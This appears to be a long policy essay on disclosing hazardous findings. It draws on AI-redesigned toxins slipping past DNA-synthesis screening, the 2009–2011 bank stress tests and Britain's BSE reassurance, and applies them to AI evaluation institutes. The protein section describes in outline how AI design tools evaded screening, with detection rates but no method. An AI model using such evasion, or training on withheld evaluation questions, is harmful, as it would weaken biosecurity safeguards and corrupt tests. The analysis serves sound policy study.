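| October 2023 | Two synthesis companies, US officials and a few workshop participants |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Makers of screening software, biosecurity groups and policymakers working on the response |
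| About July 2024 | Members of the industry's international consortium, with details of the patches |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out much of the data |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, with more of the data; vetted researchers can request the rest |

Patching the screening software took less time than deciding what to publish. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the main screening platforms had a patch within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then checked whether the patch worked for other proteins, eventually using 72 as starting points. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the confidential testing and patching took ten months in all. Wittmann said the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

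Before the patches, one screening tool flagged only about 23% of the altered sequences, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and in some tests of the first toxin the tools flagged none. Upgrades raised the average to 72%. That average includes designs that the researchers' computer models rated unlikely to work. The researchers cared most about designs likely to keep their harmful function, and the upgraded tools caught nearly all of those. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that an average of 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got through four widely used tools.

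Nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic, because the team made none of them in a laboratory. That was the right decision, but it means the only evidence for both the original danger and the success of the repair is predictions. AI testers have a similar problem with proxy tests.

### A custodian for the sensitive material

Some experts advised the team to publish in full so that others could check the work and build better defences, while others thought that researchers should never share information of this kind. *Science* rejected the cautious version the team submitted because nobody could have reproduced the study from the description. Peer reviewers wanted some of the missing details.

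The researchers took the problem to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the study, said they asked what someone could do with each piece of data and how much easier it would make an attack than what was already public. Much of the data passed this test, and the *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, included much more of it than the preprint of the previous December.

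They sorted what remained into three tiers. The least sensitive tier holds the altered protein sequences. The second also records whether the screening software caught each one, which would save an attacker a lot of trial and error. The most sensitive tier holds the computer code that produced the sequences.

Anyone who wants access gives IBBIS their name, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Microsoft says no leading scientific journal had before formally accepted tiered access for an information hazard.

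Withholding less also made the warning more believable. Alexanian said that protein designers found this paper far more convincing than several others they had read on AI and biosecurity, which contained hardly any data, often because the writers feared revealing too much. If an institute removes every number from an alarming report, officials and lawmakers may not believe it.

IBBIS has since taken on a second set of data. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the patched tools largely work for now, but they expect them to become less effective as AI design tools improve.

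### Why the later plan worked

In 2023 the researchers could identify the people who needed the details. A few organisations make the screening software, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium includes more than 40 companies and other bodies from ten countries. Its chair, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, worked on the study. The H5N1 board, however, had to consider surveillance laboratories, vaccine developers and health ministries worldwide, and nobody had a list of them.

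The companies could also act on what they heard. They upgraded their software before publication, so the *Science* paper described a gap that was mostly closed. A few months of secrecy would not have made the H5N1 papers similarly safer to publish. Knowing the mutations might have helped with surveillance and vaccines over several years, though a third of the board doubted even this, and the methods would have been as useful to an attacker after the delay as before it.

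The researchers had no custodian in place when they found the gap, but they had one before *Science* published. They worked out the scheme only after the reviewers objected, which helps explain why the paper took so long. The H5N1 board had three months and depended on government agencies that didn't want the task.

Some of the difference comes from the dangers themselves. A toxin harms the people exposed to it, while a new flu could infect much of the world, so a leak from the custodian would do far more harm. The Microsoft team also kept quiet from the beginning, whereas Fouchier had already described his result at a conference. It is therefore unclear whether a body like IBBIS could have made the December 2011 plan work, though it would have given the board another choice.

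An AI institute that discovers a model can break into company networks faces a situation between these two cases. The defenders are nearly as scattered as the flu laboratories, but many of them can do something useful as soon as they hear about the finding. The custodian is the easiest part of the protein-design case to copy, because the institute can choose who will hold its prompts and test methods before it has any results to protect.

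### Excluded researchers and informed attackers

A custodian has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and will sometimes get it wrong. Alexanian said that most applicants should get access, that people without a recognisable institution can explain why, and that IBBIS gives its reasons to anyone it refuses and invites a reply. Even so, an independent researcher or someone at a little-known university has to explain more than a professor at Stanford. And because recipients must keep the data confidential, someone who concludes from it that the detection rates are too optimistic may not be able to publish the evidence.

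IBBIS isn't a neutral party either. Alexanian is an author of both studies and Microsoft paid for the endowment, so a critic who wants to check the results must apply to an organisation with a stake in them. This isn't evidence of unfair treatment, but the arrangement would be easier to trust if applicants could appeal to someone outside the project and IBBIS regularly published the number of requests and refusals. The H5N1 board faced the same objection on a larger scale when it worried how other countries would see the United States deciding who could read about a virus circulating in their poultry.

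However well the custodian does its job, attackers still learn from the paper that AI redesign can get a dangerous order past screening. The researchers did this with freely available tools, so withholding the code only slows attackers down. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes going further and applying vetted, tiered access to the design tools themselves.

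The small number of attackers makes this less worrying. Garcia de Jesus reports in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that, according to Diggans, "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. By the reasoning in the earlier example about software deadlines, a day of secrecy then does very little harm while early publication could do a great deal, so a long private period made sense. It is less clear that the public had to wait about 14 months, since the first patch took a week or two and the whole industry consortium knew by the summer of 2024. Alexanian's own advice was "Let's do it faster next time." Nobody had set a publication date, and doing so might have shortened the argument.

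The private work on a patch also couldn't help with orders that companies don't screen. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, and the United States has no universal screening requirement. Life scientists and AI developers have asked US lawmakers to make screening compulsory, in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

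## Bank stress tests in the United States in 2009 and Europe in 2010 and 2011

News that a bank is weak can make it fail without any attacker, because depositors and lenders may take their money out. Regulators therefore normally keep their examinations of banks confidential. But in May 2009, during a financial crisis, American regulators published their findings on each of the country's largest banks. The weak banks raised the capital they needed, and the panic eased. European regulators published similar tests in 2010 and 2011, but within months governments had to rescue some of the banks that had passed.

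### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can lose money and still repay its depositors. In a stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical recession, with figures for growth, unemployment and house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose on its mortgages, credit card loans and other assets. The regulator then checks whether each bank would still have enough capital after those losses.

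Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and capital of $80 million, and the regulator wants capital to stay at or above 6% of assets. In the imagined recession, the bank loses $70 million on its loans and earns $30 million from the rest of its business. Its capital falls to $40 million, or 4%, so it needs another $20 million. If the regulator had imagined a milder recession, with loan losses of $50 million, the same bank would have kept exactly 6% and passed.

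### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors knew that American banks faced heavy losses on mortgages, but not how much each bank would lose or what the government would do with a bank that ran short of capital. On 10 February the Treasury announced that the 19 largest bank holding companies would take a stress test and that banks in difficulty could get capital from the government. Two weeks later Ben Bernanke, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks. The regulators published their method in late April and the results on 7 May.

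*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in a harsh hypothetical recession. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine banks had enough capital to withstand this. The other ten needed to raise a total of $74.6 billion, with individual amounts ranging from $0.6 billion for PNC to $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

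The regulators published their loss estimates for each bank and each main type of loan. They also said that the total gap had been $185 billion at the end of 2008, and that asset sales, changes to the banks' capital and higher earnings than assumed had since covered $110 billion of it. Citigroup's gap had shrunk from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion. A reader who distrusted these adjustments could use the unadjusted figures.

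Each bank with a capital gap had a month to write a plan for closing it and until early November to carry out the plan. The regulators encouraged banks to go to private investors first, but banks could also apply to the Treasury for capital. Because of this public backstop, investors could expect even a bank with a large gap to get the money and stay open. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, according to the Dallas Fed (2009).

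Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino used share prices to find out whether investors learned anything from the test. Their study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, compared the banks' share returns with those predicted by a statistical model around four events: the announcement of the test, Bernanke's promise not to nationalise, the publication of the method and the publication of the results. An unusually large gap between the two suggests that investors had received new information.

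Investors had mostly worked out which banks were weak before the regulators told them, but they learned from the test results how large the capital gaps were. Shares in the ten banks later found to have gaps had fallen well behind the others before the Treasury announced the test. When the results came out, these banks' shares rose relative to the others, which surprised the researchers. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan 2011) explains that investors had probably feared larger gaps. To check this, the researchers used each bank's share movement after Bernanke's promise as a rough measure of the gap investors expected. After adjusting for that, they found that banks with larger announced gaps had lower returns.

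The researchers concluded that the test had helped to end the panic by giving investors information they lacked. This conclusion depends on their premise that missing information had caused the panic, and 19 banks is a small sample. It is also hard to separate the effect of publishing the results from the effect of public money. The government's backstop may well have done much to calm investors, since shares in the weak banks rose in February, when the government set out the terms of its capital programme and Bernanke made his promise, more than two months before the results were published.

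Heitz and Wheeler list several share-price studies of later American and European tests, which reach different conclusions about how much investors learned. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* instead measured how much credit rating agencies disagreed about the same bank, and found that they disagreed less after the American results.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

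In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published a test of 91 banks, which held 65% of the EU banking system's assets. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), only seven banks fell below the pass mark of 6%, and together they needed €3.5 billion. CEBS wrote that the results "may appear reassuring", but warned against complacency and noted that many of the banks relied on government support.

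Allied Irish Bank was one of the banks that narrowly passed, with 6.3%, according to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*. Four months later the Irish government, which had taken on enormous losses from its banks, had to ask the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue.

A new regulator, the European Banking Authority, ran the next test and published results for 90 banks in July 2011. The test used a stricter definition of capital and a pass mark of 5%. The authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) reported that eight banks failed and together needed €2.5 billion. Without the new capital they raised in 2011, the three Irish banks in the sample would have ended the imagined recession with average capital of −0.1%, so their losses would have used up all their capital.

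The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia did much better. According to the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario*, its capital would have fallen only from 12.1% to 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark. FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* noted that only eight banks did better. In October governments had to rescue Dexia for the second time in three years, and Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the Belgian part of the bank.

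The European Commission defended the test by arguing that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). The market had deteriorated, but investors were already worried about this in July, and the European Banking Authority had said so in its report.

### How the results came to be reassuring and wrong

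The 2010 European test assumed a mild recession, with zero growth in the EU's economy that year and a 0.4% contraction in 2011. The economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. CEBS thought the scenario was severe enough because it was well below the forecasts, which would have been a reasonable defence if an ordinary recession had been the main danger.

The main danger was that a government might not repay its debts. Greece was already in crisis in the spring of 2010, and European banks held large amounts of government bonds. CEBS assumed that bond prices would fall, with a loss of 23.1% on Greek bonds and 12.8% on Irish ones. But it applied these losses only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds what the bank expects to sell soon. Bonds a bank meant to keep were in its banking book, where a fall in price did not count as a loss. CEBS also stated that its method excluded a government default.

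In 2011 the European Banking Authority told banks to set money aside for risky government bonds in the banking book too. For bonds with the lowest credit rating short of default, it assumed a 36% chance of default and a 40% loss if default happened, which gives an expected loss of about 15%. A bank with €1 billion of such bonds therefore set aside about €150 million, although under the same assumptions it would lose €400 million in a default. Private bondholders lost more than 40% when Greece restructured its debt in 2012.

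An average loss suits ordinary accounting, but a stress test is supposed to show what happens if things go badly. The authority said its approach was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. If a European regulator had published the effects of a Greek default, investors might have thought that governments expected one. That was a serious reason for caution, but as a result the published test left out the event investors feared most.

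Dexia had also bought long-term bonds with short-term loans, a risk that a test of capital could easily miss. It needed lenders to keep renewing the loans, and in the autumn of 2011 they became unwilling to. CEBS had said in 2010 that it did not directly test whether banks could keep borrowing. The 2011 test allowed for more expensive borrowing, but a bank still passed or failed on its capital.

European regulators also had no money to put into banks. In *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results*, Enria (2011), chair of the European Banking Authority, said that national authorities must deal with all the weaknesses. This was a reasonable answer for German banks, but the Greek and Irish governments were themselves short of the money to rescue theirs. Greek banks also held two-thirds of the Greek government debt in the sample, and those bonds were a large part of their problem.

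The 2011 test was useful in some ways. Banks raised about €50 billion in the first four months of the year, partly to do well in it. Without this money, 20 banks would have failed the test instead of eight. The authority also warned that getting every bank above 5% was "necessary but not sufficient", and it published each bank's holdings of government debt in enough detail for investors to try harsher assumptions themselves. This information was good, but anyone who read only the list of passes and failures would have thought Dexia was among Europe's safest banks.

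Governments corrected how the tests treated government debt that October. The National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* describes a new EU requirement that banks hold enough capital to cover government bonds at market prices and reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012.

### When it can help to hide who is weak

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that true information can leave people worse off even if nobody misuses it. Suppose a hundred families know that lightning will burn down one of their houses this year, but not which one. Each can pay 1% of the price of a house into a fund that replaces it. But if a perfect forecaster names the house on 1 January, the other 99 families have no reason to pay, and the unlucky family can't buy insurance. If nobody can prevent the fire, the forecast only stops the families from sharing the loss. Economists call this the Hirshleifer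 effect.

Banks share risks in a similar way when they lend to each other and sell each other assets. If a regulator reveals which banks will do badly, others may stop dealing with them. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, accepted that publication helps investors to discipline badly run banks but described several other drawbacks. Banks may choose assets that look good in the test. Investors may overreact to a published result because each knows the others have seen it, and those who leave first in a run do better. And if traders rely on the regulator's findings, they do less research of their own, so regulators can learn less from market prices.

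Goldstein and Yaron Leitner's *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018) models what a regulator should publish when banks need to share risks. In the model, publishing nothing is best in good times. In bad times the regulator has to publish something, and may do best by giving the same passing grade to the strong banks and some of the weak ones.

An invented example shows why. Each of ten banks will lose its funding and fail unless investors value it at 100 or more. Six are worth 110 and four are worth 80. Investors know these numbers, but only the regulator knows which four are worth 80.

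| What the regulator does | Banks that survive |
|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 0 |
| Publishes every result | 6 |
| Passes the six strong banks and three weak ones | 9 |
| Publishes every result, and the government adds 20 to each weak bank | 10 |

If the regulator publishes nothing, investors value every bank at the average, which is (6 × 110 + 4 × 80) / 10 = 98, and all ten fail. If it publishes everything, the four weak banks fail. If it passes the six strong banks and three of the weak ones, the banks that pass are worth an average of (6 × 110 + 3 × 80) / 9 = 100, so all nine survive. Passing the fourth weak bank too would bring the average back to 98, and all ten would fail. In better times, with seven strong banks and three weak ones, the average would be 101, and all ten would survive even if the regulator published nothing.

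Investors who know the regulator's rule are not deceived. They know that a third of the banks with a pass are weak, though the regulator doesn't tell them which ones, and they pay a fair price on average. If the regulator told investors that every bank with a pass was sound, it would be deceiving them. It would also be constantly tempted to pass one more bank, and if investors suspected that it had done so, the passes would stop protecting anyone.

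The last row of the table shows the effect of a public backstop. With 80 of public capital, all ten banks would survive even if the regulator published every result. With only 20, the government could save just one weak bank if the regulator published everything, so seven would survive. If the regulator instead passed nine banks and the government rescued the tenth, all ten would survive.

*Runs versus Lemons* (Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, 2017) argues that how much a government should reveal about its banks depends on how much money it has to support them. When investors can't tell good banks from bad, good banks find it hard to raise money because investors fear buying into a bad one (a "lemon"). Publishing test results solves this problem but can start a run on the bad banks. A government with enough money can stop the run by guaranteeing the banks' debts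 or giving them capital, so it can risk a more revealing test. A government with little money has a reason to reveal less.

The American tests in 2009 and the European tests in 2010 and 2011 fit this pattern well, though two cases can't establish a general rule. But the theory doesn't justify the European tests, because in the models the regulator knows which banks are weak and investors understand how it decides what to publish. In 2011, nobody told investors that some weak banks had passed, and Dexia seems to have passed because the test measured the wrong things. A regulator with little money might have good reason to publish less, but not to publish a high mark for a bank that is about to fail.

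### Publishing the test as well as the results

The Federal Reserve still tests large American banks every year, publishes the results, and uses them to set how much capital each bank must hold. For years it kept much of its models' detail secret, partly to stop banks from arranging their assets to suit the test. The banks objected that they could not check or challenge the results. Hintze (2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs argued that the secrecy made capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjust.

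In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing each stress test model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its assumptions and limitations (Federal Reserve, 2025). It would also invite comments on each year's hypothetical recession before using it in the test. A board member who supported the plan argued that openness would make people more confident that the test was fair, and that public comments would improve the models (Federal Reserve, 2025).

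Michael Barr, another member of the board, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he warned that banks would game the test and that it would come to provide "illusory comfort". A bank that has the equations can work out which loans produce the smallest losses in the model and make more of them. If those loans are really just as risky as others, the bank's result would improve without the bank becoming any safer.

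Barr also expected the comment process to make the test slow to change. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so it could first revise its models in light of the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the requirements at outdated levels.

The Federal Reserve Board approved final rules for its stress tests by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments on the models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but a sudden deterioration at a bank will at first have only half its effect on them.

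AI evaluators have more reason than the Federal Reserve to keep part of the test secret, because training a model on published questions is easier than changing a bank's lending. But the banks' complaint also applies to AI, since a developer can't properly challenge a result without knowing how the institute reached it. An institute can partly address this by publishing how it scores its tests and what they are meant to measure, while keeping the questions private.

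### From bank runs to AI capabilities

The strongest argument for hiding a bank's weakness is that announcing it can destroy the bank, but an AI model does not become better at breaking into networks because people read that it can. Investors may sell in alarm, as they sold bitcoin after the cryptography warning of December 2026, but the fall in price did not make the attack any easier. An alarming result about a model mainly leads people to defend themselves, copy the ability or demand regulation. Copying is harmful, but an institute can't prevent it by giving a dangerous model a passing grade.

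Something like the Hirshleifer effect could still occur. If an institute reported that a model could take over the kind of network most hospitals use, insurers might refuse to cover hospitals against such attacks. But a hospital can disconnect old machines and install updates, whereas the family in the example could do nothing about the lightning. A forecast is far more useful to people who can still prevent the loss, as defenders often can when they hear of an AI capability early.

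Grouping strong and weak cases together also does less good in AI than in banking. A weak bank that keeps its funding may recover, which would benefit its depositors. Suppose an institute reported that nine of ten AI models had adequate safeguards when it knew that three of the nine did not. Customers would go on using the three, so the developers would keep their sales and have less reason to improve the safeguards. Attackers could still get past those safeguards, leaving everyone else exposed.

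The idea of a backstop applies better to AI testing, although an AI institute has nothing like the Treasury's money. It needs someone who can act on a bad result, such as a developer ready to restrict access to the model or software firms with updates to send out. When nobody has a response ready, officials will be tempted to choose a milder test or wording, as European regulators were when they ruled out a government default in their tests.

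American officials announced the capital programme in February 2009, before they had any results. An AI institute could similarly ask a developer, before testing begins, what it will do if the model proves dangerous, and publish the answer. A bad result would then come with a plan, and the institute would have less reason to soften the result. This works only if the developer follows the plan, since the institute can't compel it to.

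An AI institute has to decide how long the model may work, which tools it gets and whether its safeguards are on, just as bank regulators had to decide how severe a recession to assume. A model that can't take over a network in an hour may manage it in a day, so a report that it "did not succeed" could be true and still mislead readers about what a patient attacker could do. The European Banking Authority at least gave investors the figures they needed to try harsher assumptions. An AI institute could do the same without revealing its prompts, by reporting how often the model succeeded when given an hour, a day and a week.

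## Mad cow disease in Britain and the cost of reassurance

For years, the British government reassured people that beef was safe by repeating a scientific opinion without its qualifications. In March 1996 it had to announce that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread from cattle to people. A public inquiry later found that officials had mostly believed what they said, so the case shows how honest people can mislead the public while trying to keep it calm.

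### What officials knew from 1986

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) is a fatal disease that leaves tiny holes in a cow's brain. Pathologists at the agriculture ministry's veterinary laboratory recognised it as a new disease in November 1986. It looked like scrapie, which sheep had carried for more than two centuries with no sign that people caught it from eating sheep. In December the laboratory's head of pathology warned his superiors in a note that a cattle form of scrapie could badly damage exports and might have repercussions for people. He marked the note confidential for those reasons. For the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted what its staff could say about the disease, so many vets who might have reported cases didn't know what to look for.

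By the end of that year a ministry epidemiologist had traced BSE to cattle feed made with the remains of other animals, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. It also asked a small group of scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, whether people were in danger. The group reported in February 1989 that the risk appeared remote, largely because scrapie seemed harmless to people. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

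In November 1989 the government banned the brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food because they were the most likely to carry the infection. From then on, the safety of beef depended partly on slaughterhouse workers removing them properly.

Six months later, vets diagnosed a similar disease in a pet cat. Nobody had ever seen a cat with scrapie, so the comparison Southwood's group had relied on now looked weaker. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The government's chief medical officer said everyone, including children and hospital patients, could eat beef safely.

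### How the caveats disappeared

"Beef is safe" can mean either that BSE can't infect people or that slaughterhouses remove the parts that might infect them. The government had evidence only for the second claim. Lord Phillips's BSE Inquiry (2000) found that some official statements didn't mention that safety depended on everyone following the precautions. People took these statements to mean that BSE could not spread to humans.

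Newspapers covered the cat at length, and the BSE Inquiry found that officials did not conceal the growing evidence against the scrapie comparison. But they never told the public that this evidence had changed the perceived likelihood of human infection. A newspaper reader would have had to know why the comparison mattered, notice that the cat's case undermined it and revise the official conclusion without help.

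Ministers and officials also cited the Southwood group's judgement that the risk was "remote" for years as if it were an established scientific result. The group had offered it as a provisional judgement, based on very little evidence, and had attached a warning.

The missing caveat may have weakened the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks BSE can't infect people has little reason to worry about a scrap of spinal cord left on a carcass. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government failed to explain the possible risk even to the people who carried out and enforced the safeguards. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed inspection. It's hard to say how many infections these lapses caused, because people probably ate far more infected material before the 1989 ban than after it.

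### Officials who believed their own reassurance

The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The government was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction" because it believed that the risk to people was remote. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Independent quoted its finding that officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that human infection would never happen, and that many people who could see objectively that there was a potential risk felt the same way.

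The government also had an economic motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* described a policy of "sedation", by which ministers and civil servants hoped to prevent a consumer panic and protect beef exports. Someone who wants to protect exports and sincerely thinks beef is safe will find it easy to leave out an awkward condition.

Scientific advisers also worried about alarming the public. According to The Independent, the inquiry recommended that an advisory committee should never "water down its formulated assessment of risk" for this reason, and found that this had happened repeatedly. Softening the advice is particularly harmful because ministers rely on it. Even if nobody lies, a minister may repeat a judgement that the scientists had already made milder than their evidence, and perhaps drop another qualification.

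### After the announcement

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE (mad cow disease) was the most likely explanation. The European Union banned British beef exports a week later. The BSE Inquiry found that many people felt betrayed, and that a significant reason was the earlier impression that BSE could not infect humans.

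Dorrell also said that the risk from eating beef was "now likely to be extremely small". This was probably true, since the feed and offal bans had been in force for years. But *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* recounts that the media and the public thought the risk was much higher. After years of overconfident reassurance from the government, people no longer believed it even when its reassurance was accurate.

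The same article argues that the distrust spread to other decisions about food. Genetically modified crops were first reaching the market in 1996, and European regulators had to vouch for their safety just after the BSE announcement. The article also attributes some of the distrust to the scandal over blood transfusions contaminated with HIV, which led to criminal convictions of officials in several countries. The British government moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency in 2000.

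The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than many scientists feared, so "remote" was a fair description of the risk to any one person eating a steak. But nobody could have known in 1990 that the toll would be so low. Even in 2000, Neil Ferguson and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with an eventual total of anywhere between 63 and 136,000 cases. People who had heard about the uncertainty could have decided for themselves whether to keep eating beef.

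### What it costs to raise a forecast in steps

Officials in the BSE case mostly believed their mild statements, but an institute that releases an alarming conclusion in stages does not believe the mild statements it makes first. Simple arithmetic shows the harm this does.

Suppose an institute has tested several AI models, and its evidence supports a 60% chance that within a year criminals will have a model that can take over an ordinary company's network. Because the institute worries that this figure would cause alarm, it plans to announce 15% in January, 35% in April and 60% in July, without waiting for new evidence.

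An honest forecast can rise as evidence comes in, but the forecaster can't expect it to rise on average, because the current figure should already include any expected change. Suppose the institute will run one more round of tests, after which its forecast will be either 80% or 40%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it should say 60% now, which is the average. If 80% is twice as likely as 40%, it should say about 67%. Statisticians call a series of forecasts with this property a martingale. An institute that says 15% in January while planning to say 60% in July knows that its January figure is too low.

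Outsiders can use the same reasoning to check an institute's record. If its forecasts are honest, those that start at 15% can reach 60% at most a quarter of the time. If half of them got there, the average later forecast would be at least 30%, so 15% would have been too low. One rise from 15% to 60% proves nothing, because an honest forecaster might have learned something new. But honest forecasting would produce five such rises in a row, on unrelated questions, less than one time in a thousand. A critic would have to count all the institute's forecasts, including those that fell and never made the news.

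Forecasters often measure accuracy by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast. A forecast of 15% has an error of 0.7225 if the event happens and 0.0225 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 60%, the 15% forecast has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.7225 + 0.4 × 0.0225 = 0.4425. The honest forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.24, which no forecaster with the same evidence could avoid.

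| Published figure | Expected squared error | Excess over the honest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.4425 | 0.2025 |
| 35% | 0.3025 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.0100 |
| 60% | 0.2400 | 0 |

The excess error is the square of the gap between the published figure and the honest one, so doubling an understatement quadruples the excess error. The 50% row shows the result of guessing with no information. The institute's first statement has 20 times the excess error of that guess, so readers would have been better off not seeing it.

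An inaccurate forecast does harm when someone relies on it. Imagine a firm that can protect its network for £1 million and would lose £4 million if criminals with such a model attacked it unprotected. Assume that criminals will attack if they get the model. Protection is then worth buying if the chance of their getting it is above 25%. If the firm hears in January that the chance is 60%, it expects to lose £2.4 million without protection and should start work immediately. If it hears 15% instead, it expects to lose only £600,000, so it waits until April, when it hears 35%. If the work takes six months, the firm will have its protection in October instead of July.

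Once this firm has started work, the remaining error does it no harm. But a firm whose protection is more expensive, and which would act only above 40%, waits until July and loses both stages. Firms that would act even at 10% lose nothing. Raising a forecast in steps therefore does the most harm to organisations whose decision is fairly close, and the institute is unlikely to know which ones they are.

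Readers might learn to correct for the institute's habit of understating risks. If everyone knows that it says 15% when it means 60%, firms will act in January and the mild figure won't calm anyone. The institute will also be unable to report a real 15%, because nobody will believe it. The British government was in roughly this position in 1996, when it correctly told people that beef was now safe.

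Releasing the details in stages doesn't create this error. The institute can report 60% in January, withhold its prompts and attack steps, and release more in April and July. The published figure is right from the start, and each firm can compare it with its own costs. Some readers may doubt a number that comes with little evidence and move only part of the way towards it, as protein designers did with earlier biosecurity papers that contained hardly any data. The institute doesn't intend that error, and can reduce it by having an outside expert examine the full results.

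### What people can infer from silence

An institute that doesn't want to publish a misleading number might prefer to publish nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why silence may not keep an alert audience calm. They wrote mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but their reasoning also applies to institutes.

Suppose everyone knows that an institute has tested a model and has a risk score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The institute wants people to think the risk is low. It can publish the true score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. If people took silence to mean an average score of 50, the institute would publish any score below 50 and withhold the rest. People would realise this and take silence to mean a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average. The institute would then publish any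 score below 75, which would raise the average unpublished score to 87.5. The same reasoning repeats until people take silence to mean the worst possible score.

The argument breaks down when the institute may have nothing to publish. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers whose investors can't tell whether the managers have received any news. If the scores are the same as before but there is a 50% chance that the institute has no result, perhaps because the developer never gave it access, then in equilibrium people treat silence as a score of about 59. The institute publishes anything lower and hides anything higher, so a model that scored 95 looks no worse than one that scored 60.

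Silence also hurts institutes that have no result. Without any test, the best estimate would be 50, but people assume 59 when an institute is silent because some silent institutes are hiding something. If the chance that the institute had no result were only 10%, people would read silence as about 76. Outsiders therefore learn more from silence when they know that a test has finished, so an institute that reveals this makes its result harder to hide.

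Even then, silence is more ambiguous in practice than in these models. An institute may say nothing because it wants to keep people calm, but also because a confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure, staff are still checking the result, or the finding would help attackers. Specialists may correctly suspect bad news, but most hospital managers, who most need to prepare, don't follow AI testing closely enough to notice that a report is missing and so will infer nothing.

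### Reasons to be slow with bad news

Striking early findings often turn out to be exaggerated or wrong. In 2005, John Ioannidis examined highly cited medical studies, including 45 that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted seven of these and found weaker effects for another seven. Famous results are particularly prone to exaggeration because a study that overstates an effect by chance is more likely to attract attention. If an institute runs fifty tests and announces the most frightening score, that score is prone to exaggeration for the same reason.

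If similar results have usually shrunk on closer examination, the institute should allow for this in its first figure. When the raw results suggest 80%, for example, it may honestly say 60%. Cutting the figure to 15% because 60% would upset people is different, since no evidence supports that cut. The institute can also say that it has not finished testing and give a wide range. Southwood's group was right to call its judgement provisional, and the harm came when others repeated the judgement without saying it was provisional.

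Warnings that prove wrong also reduce trust. In 1976 American officials feared that a swine flu found at an army base would cause a pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never arrived, and the government stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves. Vaccination was expensive and carried its own risk, so a mistaken warning was bound to do harm.

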